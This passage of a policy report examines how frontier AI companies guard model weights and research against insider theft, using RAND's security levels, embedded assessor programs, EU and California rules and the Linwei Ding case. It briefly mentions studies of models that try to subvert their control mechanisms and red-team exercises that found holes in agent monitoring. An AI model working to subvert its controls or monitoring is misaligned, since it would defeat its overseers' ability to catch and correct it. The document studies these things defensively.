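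The number of interviews is weaker evidence than it seems. Both totals include many people who had never worked at an AI lab, and the employees most willing to talk are probably the most worried. One researcher, for example, took Jeremie Harris aside during a lab tour and asked him to recommend that the government nationalize frontier research. Several witnesses may also have been repeating one rumor, since the Harrises call Silicon Valley gossip a "surprisingly reliable" source. Their investigation overlapped with Aschenbrenner's time at OpenAI, so some of the testimony that seems to confirm his account could have come from his own circle.

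The witnesses had a reason to stay anonymous. One former researcher said labs were trying to crack down on staff they suspected of talking to the government. But because the labs are also unnamed, companies can't answer the accusations, and readers can't tell whether the café workers and the complacent security official had the same employer.

For the 2025 report, the Harrises toured an AI data center in November 2024 with former special forces operators. One operator judged that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. The center's security lead estimated that getting the facility running again would take at least six months and perhaps a year. The Harrises put the facility's value at $2 billion and blacked out the method of attack before publication. The tour concerned sabotage rather than theft, but it is a stronger form of evidence than the interviews about the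 labs, because someone with relevant experience inspected a real site and the site's security lead responded.

The State Department told The Washington Times that Gladstone's work was "just one of many sources" it might consult, and it didn't confirm or dispute any particular finding. Google DeepMind replied that it took security seriously. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't respond. The newspaper also reported that Google DeepMind had told House lawmakers in 2023 that it was rethinking how it published its work because of what China might do with it.

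Gladstone has a business interest in these warnings, since it sells advice on AI risks to governments. Edouard Harris said in a Gladstone AI press release that he and his brother were at first somewhat skeptical about regulating the companies, and that the insiders persuaded them otherwise. The testimony is fairly good evidence that by early 2024 employees at more than one company thought their employer's security was inadequate, and that some had told executives so without success. It doesn't establish how often theft occurred.

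### Why the public ratings can't score security

Public ratings avoid the problem of unnamed labs, because every company is assessed on the same questions and the results are published by name. The best known is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts read the evidence and graded the domains they knew, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta received a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

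None of these grades includes a score for protection against theft. The institute writes that it "cannot assess" what companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. It looks instead at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their AI systems. For example, one indicator covers whether a company tests its models for the ability to carry out cyberattacks, but a company could do those tests thoroughly and still let any engineer copy the weights.

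Other indicators are less relevant than their titles suggest. "Bug Bounties for System Vulnerabilities" covers rewards for people who find safety problems in a model's behavior. "Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions" covers catching a misaligned model (one that works against its developer's intentions) when staff use it inside the company, but not catching dishonest staff.

The nearest match is "Risk Treatment", one of four indicators in the domain on safety frameworks, which are the documents in which companies explain how they will manage severe risks. It covers containment, safeguards on released models and evidence that a model is safe. If the four indicators counted equally, Risk Treatment would make up about 4% of the overall grade, and containment only part of that, but reviewers chose their own weightings. Anthropic received a B- for the whole domain, OpenAI a C+, Google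 DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Because these grades cover the whole domain, readers can't tell from them how well any of the five companies protects its model weights.

A second rating, by the nonprofit SaferAI, covers only the published frameworks. SaferAI assesses how a company identifies, analyzes and treats risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The Future of Life Institute used these four headings for a domain of its own rating and drew on SaferAI's evidence, though its own reviewers did the grading. Agreement between the two ratings would therefore be weaker evidence than agreement between separate investigations.

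A close reading of a framework can show that a company has promised too little about security, but not whether it keeps its promises. The company can also rewrite them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the institute's finding that the largest companies had weakened important commitments. Those commitments were mainly about pausing development, but companies put their security promises in the same kind of document.

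The index depends heavily on what companies choose to publish. The institute used their reports and policies, along with research papers, news coverage and a 35-question survey. Five of the nine companies answered the survey: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. The institute says it can't independently verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also has trouble telling whether a company that discloses little is also doing little. xAI skipped the survey for the first time and fell from fourth place to seventh. Skipping it may explain part of that drop, because answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators.

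Companies have a defensible reason to say little about security, since a detailed account of their defenses would help a thief. A rating that rewarded such detail would push them to publish it. Whistleblowing, which the survey covers in 16 questions, is easier to rate from outside. It is indirectly relevant to theft because employees often learn of a weakness before anyone else does. A good grade on whistleblowing would mean that someone like Aschenbrenner had a protected way to complain, though not that the company would fix the problem.

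### What the resident assessors were asked to examine

Assessors who work inside a company can look at what it doesn't publish. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to admit such a team, comparing the arrangement to bank supervision, in which officials sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. According to his description, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), the assessors would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", report incidents and help to assess the alignment of models and their training process.

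The first team came from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Six METR staff got company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Amodei's wording is broad enough to include security. Anthropic has made public commitments about protecting its weights, and critics dispute whether it has kept them, so an assessor who verifies commitments could start there. METR's published work at the company has covered other topics. In October and November it reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on misaligned models in high-stakes settings and on AI that automates research. It also studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.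 The consulting firm Accenture has a separate agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists Accenture's tasks as testing models by simulated attack, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards.

OpenAI's program has a narrower remit. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, covers model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. The company chose four organizations:

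- Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI, is sending six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes their goal as finding out whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that control them, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.
- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model earns rewards for successful answers. It also plans a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
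- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review the company's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which analyzes the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers to monitor and debug training.

No assignment announced at either company tests whether an employee could steal weights, code or research. In these announcements, "safeguards" and "monitoring" refer to models. An assessor might notice a weakness in staff access during other work, but nobody has publicly asked an assessor to look for one.

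METR's earlier exercises came closest. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of the internal systems Anthropic uses for security and for monitoring AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer), and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, where a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, also found new vulnerabilities.

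Those results are partly relevant to insider theft. An engineer could steal files by telling an agent to gather them, and a gap in the agent monitoring might hide the theft. But agent monitoring wouldn't detect an engineer who copied the files by hand or photographed a screen. The METR team at Anthropic already has company equipment, which is much of what it would need to simulate an employee's theft with a dummy file.

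### What the assessors may publish

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. However, the company had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could still freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

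A report on security would probably have even more removed, and with better reason, since publishing an unfixed weakness invites people to exploit it. Under the same terms, METR could presumably publish a general conclusion about the risk of theft and say that the evidence had been left out. Outsiders would know more than they do now, but they would have to trust METR's judgment.

OpenAI's rules vary by assessor. Apollo will publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that anyone on the team could download the weights. If OpenAI declined to attest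 to that, and Apollo had no permission to check the system, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined an attestation and how this limited its conclusions.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes further limits. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

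Transluce says its access is not "employee-level". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised that level in September, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz welcomes the program but argues that it falls short of the promise. Restricting visitors is still ordinary least privilege, since an assessor who studies alignment tests doesn't need to be able to export weights. But OpenAI decides which requests to grant, and the same refusal could protect a secret or hide a problem. Transluce will partly address this by publishing what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions.

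Gyges objects that METR isn't independent enough to check Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a shared research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has at the company. That seriously limits METR as a regulator, but it matters less for a test with a clear outcome, such as whether a dummy file left the building, provided METR is free to publish the result.

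Resident assessors are also insiders, and a spy who recruited one might learn about more than one company. OpenAI screens Transluce's staff before they start and has them work on devices it provides. METR (2026) sorts its own confidential information into six levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. In August, METR disclosed that someone had stolen a key to its account for using public AI models, and that attackers had later probed its public systems for weaknesses. It believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information.

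## RAND's security levels and who has adopted them

An assessor testing whether an employee could steal a model would first have to decide how capable a thief to imitate. The best-known scale for this is the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, in RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights. Google DeepMind has used the scale to set security targets, and the European Union's code of practice for AI companies cites it. In 2026, RAND researchers published a matching scale for algorithmic insights.

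### How RAND built the scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in senior security jobs. Twelve were information security specialists, half from government and half from industry. The rest were four independent AI experts who had once worked at frontier organizations and two specialists in insider threats.

The researchers used interviews and published cases to compile a list of 38 ways to steal weights, ranging from guessing a password to a military takeover of the data center. They included a method if they found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that weren't public. A government can bribe, extort or plant employees, but it can also influence the company as a whole, for example through an investor who promotes a partnership that gives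 another institution access.

RAND points out that a spy doesn't have to reveal who they work for. If an employee thinks the company should be more open, the spy can pretend to share that aim, and the employee may help without being bribed or threatened, and without knowing that a government is involved. So the risk extends well beyond employees with family in a hostile country. RAND also mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device, which the bribed cleaner in Andreessen's post could plug in.

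The experts then rated how feasible each method was for five categories of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5, assuming the victim was an average technology company with only basic security. Most experts commented on a minority of the methods, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published scores are the researchers' estimates of the central opinion. Opinions varied little on ordinary hacking but widely on human intelligence, break-ins and attacks through suppliers, though the experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. The scores are informed judgments that nobody has checked against a count of real thefts from AI companies.

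### Five levels and five attackers

RAND defines its categories of attacker by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each security level includes all the controls of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Size of the operation | Main controls added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multi-factor login, least privilege, access logs, encrypted weights |
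| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, logs of all sensitive access, outside penetration tests, regular staff training |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or one employee with sensitive access | Few copies of the weights, restricted interfaces, two-person approval, an insider-threat program |
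| SL4 | Intelligence agencies and leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Physically separate storage for weights, hardware limits on outgoing data, no phones nearby, closer monitoring of staff |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence, supervised access for everyone |

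RAND's security levels first cover insider threats at SL3. RAND says explicitly that SL2 does not cover them, although they are one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. A company could therefore meet every requirement of SL1 and SL2 without designing any defense against a dishonest employee.

Even SL3 is meant to stop only insiders with much less money and expertise than a criminal syndicate, such as a disgruntled researcher. A state-directed insider has an employee's access and can also draw on an intelligence agency's technicians, money and advice, which puts the operation in the range of SL4 or SL5. SL3 is therefore a minimum for defending against state-directed insiders, the case that worries Aschenbrenner and Gladstone most.

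### What SL3 requires

To meet SL3, a company first reduces the number of copies of its model weights. It keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, on machines that don't also run less secure workloads, and researchers can't make their own copies. Setting up the model in a new data center requires a full copy, so several people must approve each one, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer.

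The company then reduces the number of people with access. RAND suggests that at most 20 people should be able to copy the weights, 50 should work with them directly on an isolated network, and 100 should be able to run their own code on them but take out only a little data. Permissions expire unless someone renews them. The experts disagreed sharply about these numbers. Some thought weights could not be secure unless access was cut to the low tens of people, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

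Even the people with access don't get to read the file freely. RAND offers three ways to let them work:

- They can use software that the security team has checked, which returns only the model's answers or the values that a training run needs. The check has to be thorough. A harmless-looking function that returns one weight at a time would let an engineer collect the whole model by running it over and over.
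- They can run any code they like on a server that limits how much data comes out. The suggested limit is 1% of the size of the weights per year.
- They can work without limits in a room where the computers have no outside connections and no storage device may enter or leave.

The output limit depends on how many people share it. RAND's example gives each approved researcher one gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. One researcher would need 83 years to remove a terabyte, while fifty researchers working together, or one hacker in control of all 50 accounts, would need 20 months. They would need only two months if a compressed or partial copy a tenth of the size were enough, and RAND advises companies to assume that it might be. This allowance is far looser than the 1% limit, so a company would have to calculate the total for its own model.

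Two-person approval also covers changes to sensitive code, since an engineer working alone could otherwise rewrite the interface and remove its limits. Security staff review sensitive actions before they take effect, which may cause significant delays.

The insider-threat program begins with a background check on every employee. People with access to the weights also go through extensive screening every six months, so the company doesn't depend on a single check at hiring. It also trains staff to report suspicious behavior. RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, others had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest. In the remaining cases, apparently nobody had, so a company can't rely on colleagues alone.

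Finally, the company pays an elite outside team to attack it. The team gets the system's design, its source code and an employee's login, so it can test what a real insider could do. The company must also have two independent layers of defense, which the team tests separately. If either layer fails, the whole system fails. An ordinary security certificate doesn't require a company to pass this kind of test.

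SL3 would change how researchers work. According to RAND, popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings needs full access to the weights, so it doesn't fit any of the three permitted ways of working. The security team would need at least two dozen people or 5% of the company's headcount, whichever is larger. A company with 2,000 employees would need 100.

### Levels for algorithmic insights

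SL3 would do little to stop a researcher from describing a training method to a friend. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for protecting this kind of knowledge against the same five attackers. A company first has to meet a suitable level for its weights, because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them.

Of the study's 20 experts, half attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and half contributed in writing. The researchers interviewed eight of them individually and also searched the literature for documented cases of espionage and theft. The experts judged whether each attacker could use each method of attack, and whether defenses could stop it. The researchers converted these yes-or-no answers into scores and compared the attackers' strength with that of the defenses. They used the resulting "gap scores"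 to find where a level was too weak or needlessly strong, and adjusted the levels accordingly. They then collected comments from participants in the Frontier Model Forum.

Only one of the 20 experts listed AI research as an area of expertise. Most of the others knew about security engineering, security management, hardware or human intelligence. The study is therefore better evidence about how a spy might get a secret than about how much a security measure would slow a research team.

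Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 methods of attack, 38 of them from the report on weights. The six new ones include reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing out information in friendly conversation and learning from former employees. The experts thought amateurs could use several of the methods, because these depend on the victim's mistakes, such as leaving a password exposed.

Weights are easier to contain than what researchers know, write down and say to each other, because a company can put weights on a few servers and keep them off laptops, which rules out many attacks at once. Many engineers also need to understand a method to use it. Outsiders may be able to work out part of a model's design from its answers and speed, without an insider's help.

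ISL1 adds little to the basic controls for weights. At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it, and the company follows a set procedure when someone leaves. These measures are cheap, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many companies may already have them.

Formal compartments begin at ISL3. Each has a list of authorized people and its own confidentiality agreement. The company bans personal devices and removable storage for AI research, restricts copying from the screen and uses software to look for unusual behavior.

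At ISL4, the operating system separates the compartments, so even an administrator in one can't read another's files. Opening the most sensitive material requires two people. Staff must report certain relationships and follow strict rules on foreign travel. They must also take vacations, partly because a colleague who covers for them may notice something odd. The company can plant a slightly different false detail in each copy of a document so that it can trace a leak.

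Working under ISL5 is like working at a secret weapons laboratory. Staff pass government-style vetting, work in no more than one of the top compartments, and cannot work on the protected insights from home. Some might live on site.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what each level would require but don't recommend one. They also decline to say which insights companies should keep secret, and note that publishing some insights can advance science. A company might reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights if it thinks thieves are more likely to want the weights. The study therefore supports neither Aschenbrenner's case for secrecy nor Horowitz's case for openness.

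### What compartmentalization costs

At ISL4, the barrier that confines a spy to one area of research also stops honest researchers from learning about each other's work. If the reasoning team has a problem that the data team solved last year, the two teams might not know enough about each other's work to notice. Researchers can also waste months repeating an experiment that failed in another compartment. The problem is worst at ISL5, where nobody is allowed to work across the top compartments, even though someone has to combine their methods to build a model.

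Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the controls to become a noticeable burden at ISL3 and to reshape the whole organization at ISL4 and ISL5. They don't estimate how much the controls would cost or how much time they would take up. Experts from the intelligence world mostly considered soundproof rooms and shielding against electronic eavesdropping essential for stopping a state, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were necessary or good value.

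Whether to compartmentalize a project depends largely on how long its secrets will last. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some insights give an advantage for only a few weeks before others discover them, and some for years. If a compartment delays a project by three months to protect an idea that competitors will find on their own in two, the company would do better to leave the idea unprotected. The same delay might be worthwhile for a method that could stay ahead for three years. Companies can't always tell in advance how long an advantage will last, but they can compartmentalize a few promising projects and leave most research open to all staff.

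### Stated targets and verified results

Google DeepMind has tied its security targets to RAND's scale, according to passages quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' safety policies. At the first threshold for models that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the company's target is security level 2. It reasons that the groups that would benefit most from such a model have few resources and are unlikely to be able to steal it.

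That reasoning doesn't account for insiders, whom RAND excludes from SL2. A terrorist group wouldn't need to break into Google if an employee posted the weights online. Google DeepMind itself says a leak of such a model could be highly damaging.

For models that could automate AI research, the company recommends level 4, but says the whole frontier AI field would have to adopt it. It defines its levels as "generally aligned" with RAND's, a phrase that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticizes as vague. According to a footnote, the company means RAND's goals and principles rather than the specific measures, so it could say that it meets level 4 even if more than 20 people can copy the weights. Anthropic has its own standard, ASL-3.

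These are targets, and there is much less evidence about what companies have achieved. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the AI safety organization FAR.AI, the speaker gave a personal estimate that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4. The speaker said that companies had not stated this publicly. If the estimate was right, most of them were only beginning to build defenses against their own staff.

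RAND says its lists of controls are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and it doesn't certify anyone. A company's claim to have reached SL3 is therefore a self-assessment unless an outsider has checked it. The most convincing check would be the outside team's test that SL3 itself includes, with the result published.

### What Europe and California require

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a code of practice that shows companies one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter applies to the most advanced general-purpose models. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the code is voluntary and the Commission released it on July 10, 2025.

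A company that signs must say which attackers it intends to stop, and these must include insiders. It must run background checks on employees and contractors who can read or change unreleased weights, or might reasonably obtain that access. It must also train staff to recognize and report insider threats, test their integrity periodically, and limit the number of people who can reach the weights through an unrestricted interface. At least every six months, it must check who still needs access. Regular inspections for unauthorized devices would help detect, for example, a USB cable planted by a cleaner. A company may replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same purpose, but it must explain why.

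The European Commission does not require any particular RAND level. Each company chooses its own security goal and reports to the EU's AI Office how its measures meet that goal, including how far they follow guidance such as RAND's report. The AI Office receives the company's full report, except what national security laws require the company to remove. European officials can therefore learn much more about a company's protection against insiders than the public can. But the code calls for outside security reviews only where a company's own expertise is inadequate, so officials may have to rely on the company's description.

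The code also leaves two large gaps. Its detailed rules on theft protect weights, and it has no equivalent rules for training methods. It also exempts a model if anyone can already download a more capable one, which makes sense because a thief would have little reason to steal the weaker model. The exemption probably covers more models now that Moonshot AI has released the weights of Kimi K3. A company whose model is weaker than Kimi K3 could leave it unprotected and still comply.

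California's SB 53, which became law on September 29, 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), relies on disclosure. According to Mayer Brown (2025), a large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfer by "internal or external parties". Internal parties include employees. The company must update the framework at least once a year (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

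A company may black out parts of the published framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Some redaction is sensible, but a company might also withhold the number of people who can copy the weights, even though a thief would learn very little from it and outsiders would learn a great deal.

The disclosure rule doesn't set a minimum level of protection, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The group preferred the version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature had passed, because it required reasonable cybersecurity protections. A court can enforce a duty to be reasonable after something goes wrong, but a company couldn't tell from the word "reasonable" alone whether to aim for SL2 or SL4.

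### Can companies reach the highest levels?

The main objection to the scale is that its upper levels would slow research badly and may be out of reach for years. RAND itself wrote in 2024 that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that a company would probably need help from the national security community to reach it. Under SL4, the security team could veto product decisions, and popular machine-learning software would probably fail the required review because it depends on so much outside code.

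It isn't clear how much safety a company would gain from stricter security. Some of the experts told RAND that SL3 was enough to stop any attacker. Others said no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If the second group is right, a company could accept all the restrictions of SL5 and still have its weights stolen.

In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) argues that a company that waits until it has a dangerous model will be too late to protect it, because secure data centers and supply chains take years to build while AI models improve within months. He would reserve the strictest rules for the riskiest models and have the government share the cost. Part of his evidence is weak, however, because he repeats Andreessen's "swiss cheese" line without the follow-up post, as Aschenbrenner does.

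RAND's researchers also recommend preparing early, but are more cautious about what to build. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that might need the higher levels to start with buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks, since these take longest. A company could do this without yet restricting its researchers. It might spend money on facilities it never needs, but that would be a smaller loss than years of slower research.

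A company might find better vetting especially hard to arrange alone. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, says commercial background checks are not enough to guard against foreign recruitment and proposes security clearances, or something similar, for AI companies. Clearances would also let companies see classified warnings about people trying to steal from them. But clearances can fail too, as the cases of Montes and Hanssen show.

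Other groups are trying to make SL5 practical. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, an SL5 Task Force has been building prototypes, and the Intelligence Security Lab is working on highly secure computing clusters. Security teams inside the AI companies also want better protection, but are trying not to slow development.

One of the largest obstacles is that a model serving millions of customers has to be online, which makes it very hard to isolate. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) offers a way around this. It is written mainly for a company close to fully automating its AI research, when a model may be worth more for its work inside the company than for what customers pay. Such a company could keep its best model on an isolated network and sell access to a weaker one. The standard covers research and software as well as weights. It also counts a misaligned AI model as a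 kind of insider, though it doesn't yet include controls designed for such a model.

Isolation would still leave the problem of competition. Google DeepMind wants the whole field to adopt level 4 together, with good reason. A company that adopted it alone would work more slowly, and a thief could still take a similar model from a less careful competitor. Any agreement would be hard to extend to China, where most of the known frontier models are already free to download. American companies could still agree among themselves to protect whatever lead they have. The case for this is strongest when the lead is long, because each month of delay then uses up a smaller share of it.

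The objection is much weaker against SL3 and ISL3, the levels at which defenses against insiders begin. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare the ISL3 measures to those that security-conscious defense contractors and other regulated businesses already maintain. A company can restrict copying of model weights while letting most researchers use the model as before. That would stop many employees acting alone. It wouldn't reliably stop an employee backed by a foreign intelligence service, but it would force them to take more risks.

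## Engineers accused of copying files: Linwei Ding at Google and Xuechen Li at xAI

RAND designed SL3 partly to stop a single employee who has sensitive access but little outside help. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, fits that description. He copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account over nearly a year, while looking for a better job in China. xAI accuses a former engineer, Xuechen Li, of copying files shortly before he left for OpenAI.

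### What Ding could read, and what he took

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centers. He mainly worked on making graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most companies use to train AI models, run efficiently for Google and its cloud customers. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his job gave him authorized access to confidential documents about the hardware, the software that manages it and the models that run on it.

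Ding started uploading files to a personal Google Cloud account on May 21, 2022. The Wire China, which reconstructed the case from the trial record, counted 129 files uploaded that day and nearly 600 by July. He continued at intervals until May 2, 2023. By then he had uploaded 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors argued that 105 of the documents were trade secrets.

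The indictment sorts those secrets into seven categories. They cover the design of the TPU, Google's own AI chip, and of the machines that hold TPUs and GPUs, as well as the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer and a custom network card that moves data between machines. The secrets are mostly in design documents and specifications, rather than the source code that Aschenbrenner mentioned when he cited the case.

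None of the seven categories covers model weights or a recipe for training a language model. A competitor with Ding's files would have learned a lot about how Google builds its training machines, but would still have needed the chips, the engineers and a model to train. The case still supports Aschenbrenner's worry about algorithmic secrets, because a memo on a training method is also only a few pages long, and someone could have taken it the same way.

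### His other jobs

Ding had been talking to a recruiter in China since August 2020. The recruiter introduced him to six companies over the next year and a half, with little success, and one of them thought he lacked experience in GPU research. In May 2022 he had a video call with the chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a start-up that needed a chief technology officer. He made his first upload the same month. Rongshu offered him the job in June, at about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and stock, and he accepted.

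Ding never told Google about Rongshu, although his employment agreement barred him from outside work related to Google's business. He was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and met investors there on Rongshu's behalf.

In August 2022 the chairman asked Ding over WeChat to tell Rongshu's engineers about Google's internal document library. Ding suggested waiting until he was back. When the chairman asked about confidentiality, Ding answered that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not, once a person had left the job. The law treats an engineer's general skill and experience in roughly that way, but Ding still worked at Google and was copying the documents.

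Ding split from Rongshu in April 2023 and founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology to sell software for managing large clusters of AI chips. To get into MiraclePlus, a Chinese program that trains and funds start-ups, he named a Google vice president as a reference. Prosecutors said that the vice president had never met him and that Ding had created the email address he gave for the man. The day before MiraclePlus was due to call the reference, Ding downloaded a voice changer to his work laptop. It isn't clear whether the call took place, but MiraclePlus accepted him and later took a 7% stake in Zhisuan.

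Ding told investors at a MiraclePlus event in Beijing in November 2023 that he would replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform and adapt it to conditions in China. His slides listed a state-owned supercomputer maker and a government think tank among his prospective customers. In December he prepared an application to a government talent program in Shanghai, which said his product would help China match the international level in computing infrastructure.

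Ding resembles the "entitled independent" in CERT's research, who acts mostly alone. No evidence at trial showed that a government had planted, recruited or coerced him.

### What Google's controls recorded and what its staff did

Google had most of the standard controls. Guards and badge readers protected its buildings. Staff needed two forms of identification and a device the network recognized to log in. Google limited access to the most sensitive documents to people whose jobs involved the subject, and automatically reduced the network access of employees traveling in China. It trained staff to protect its secrets and used data-loss prevention software to log certain transfers out of the network. Another system compared badge records with login locations to warn the security team if someone appeared to be in two places at once.

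Prosecutors had a legal reason to list Google's security measures in the indictment. Information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to protect it, so they had to show that Google had done so, though not that the measures were effective.

Google did not notice Ding's copying for the first 18 months. Matt Linton, a member of its security team, testified that Google's software failed to flag the copies because they lacked the information it used to recognize Google documents. The volume of data also made the copies hard to find. Google's logs capture about three trillion data points on employees' activity each day, and its software records six million uploads and downloads.

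Nobody spotted Ding in 2022, but Google noticed after he uploaded 66 more files to a second personal account on December 2, 2023, while he was in China. It noticed partly because some of the files contained information about its employees, and it suspected that he might be leaving and planning to recruit colleagues. Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, interviewed him by video on December 8. Ding said he had uploaded the files as evidence of his own work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted all his copies, and Fuller closed the case.

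Google already had records of Ding's earlier uploads, and now it had his name to search for. It didn't search his history until three weeks later, when it found the uploads almost at once. Google could have searched in December with the technology it already had, if it had required investigators to check a suspect's past transfers before accepting an explanation.

Fuller testified that during the interview Ding seemed not to be in the office and the room was very dark. It was one in the morning in China. That same day, Ding's intern used his badge to open a door at his California office, because he had asked her to scan it while he was away. She also scanned it on December 4 and 6. Google's location system should have caught the mismatch between the badge scans in California and his laptop's connection from China, but nobody acted on it.

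The intern told the court that employees often scanned badges for each other after Google began requiring staff to return to the office. If so, the attendance rule made badge records less reliable for security. A system that flags people who appear to be in two places at once is of little use if many innocent employees trigger it.

Ding resigned on December 26, with January 5 as his last day. He kept his network access, and on December 28 he tried to open a large number of internal documents, including some he did not have permission to view. A tip from outside the company about his presentation in Beijing exposed him. Nobody has said publicly who sent it. MiraclePlus had published a description of his company and his Google background the day after the event, so anyone who read it could have told Google a month earlier.

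Google suspended Ding's network access within about an hour of the tip. But it didn't lock his laptop until the next morning, and by then he had entered the campus on a guest badge and deleted thousands of PDFs from the machine. Google still had logs of his activity, and the FBI found the files in his personal account. Google collected the laptop on January 4 and referred the case to the FBI the next day. Agents searched his home on January 6, a day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

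Google's software detected Ding's small upload in December 2023, but the company learned about the large one only because an outsider told it about his start-up. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* is therefore generous in crediting Google with detecting the theft. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Intelligence Agency official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that Google's work on insider threats was "horrific".

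### Two crimes with different beneficiaries

US law has two offenses for this kind of theft, which differ in whom the thief means to benefit. Both involve a trade secret, which must be valuable because others don't have it, and its owner must take reasonable steps to protect it.

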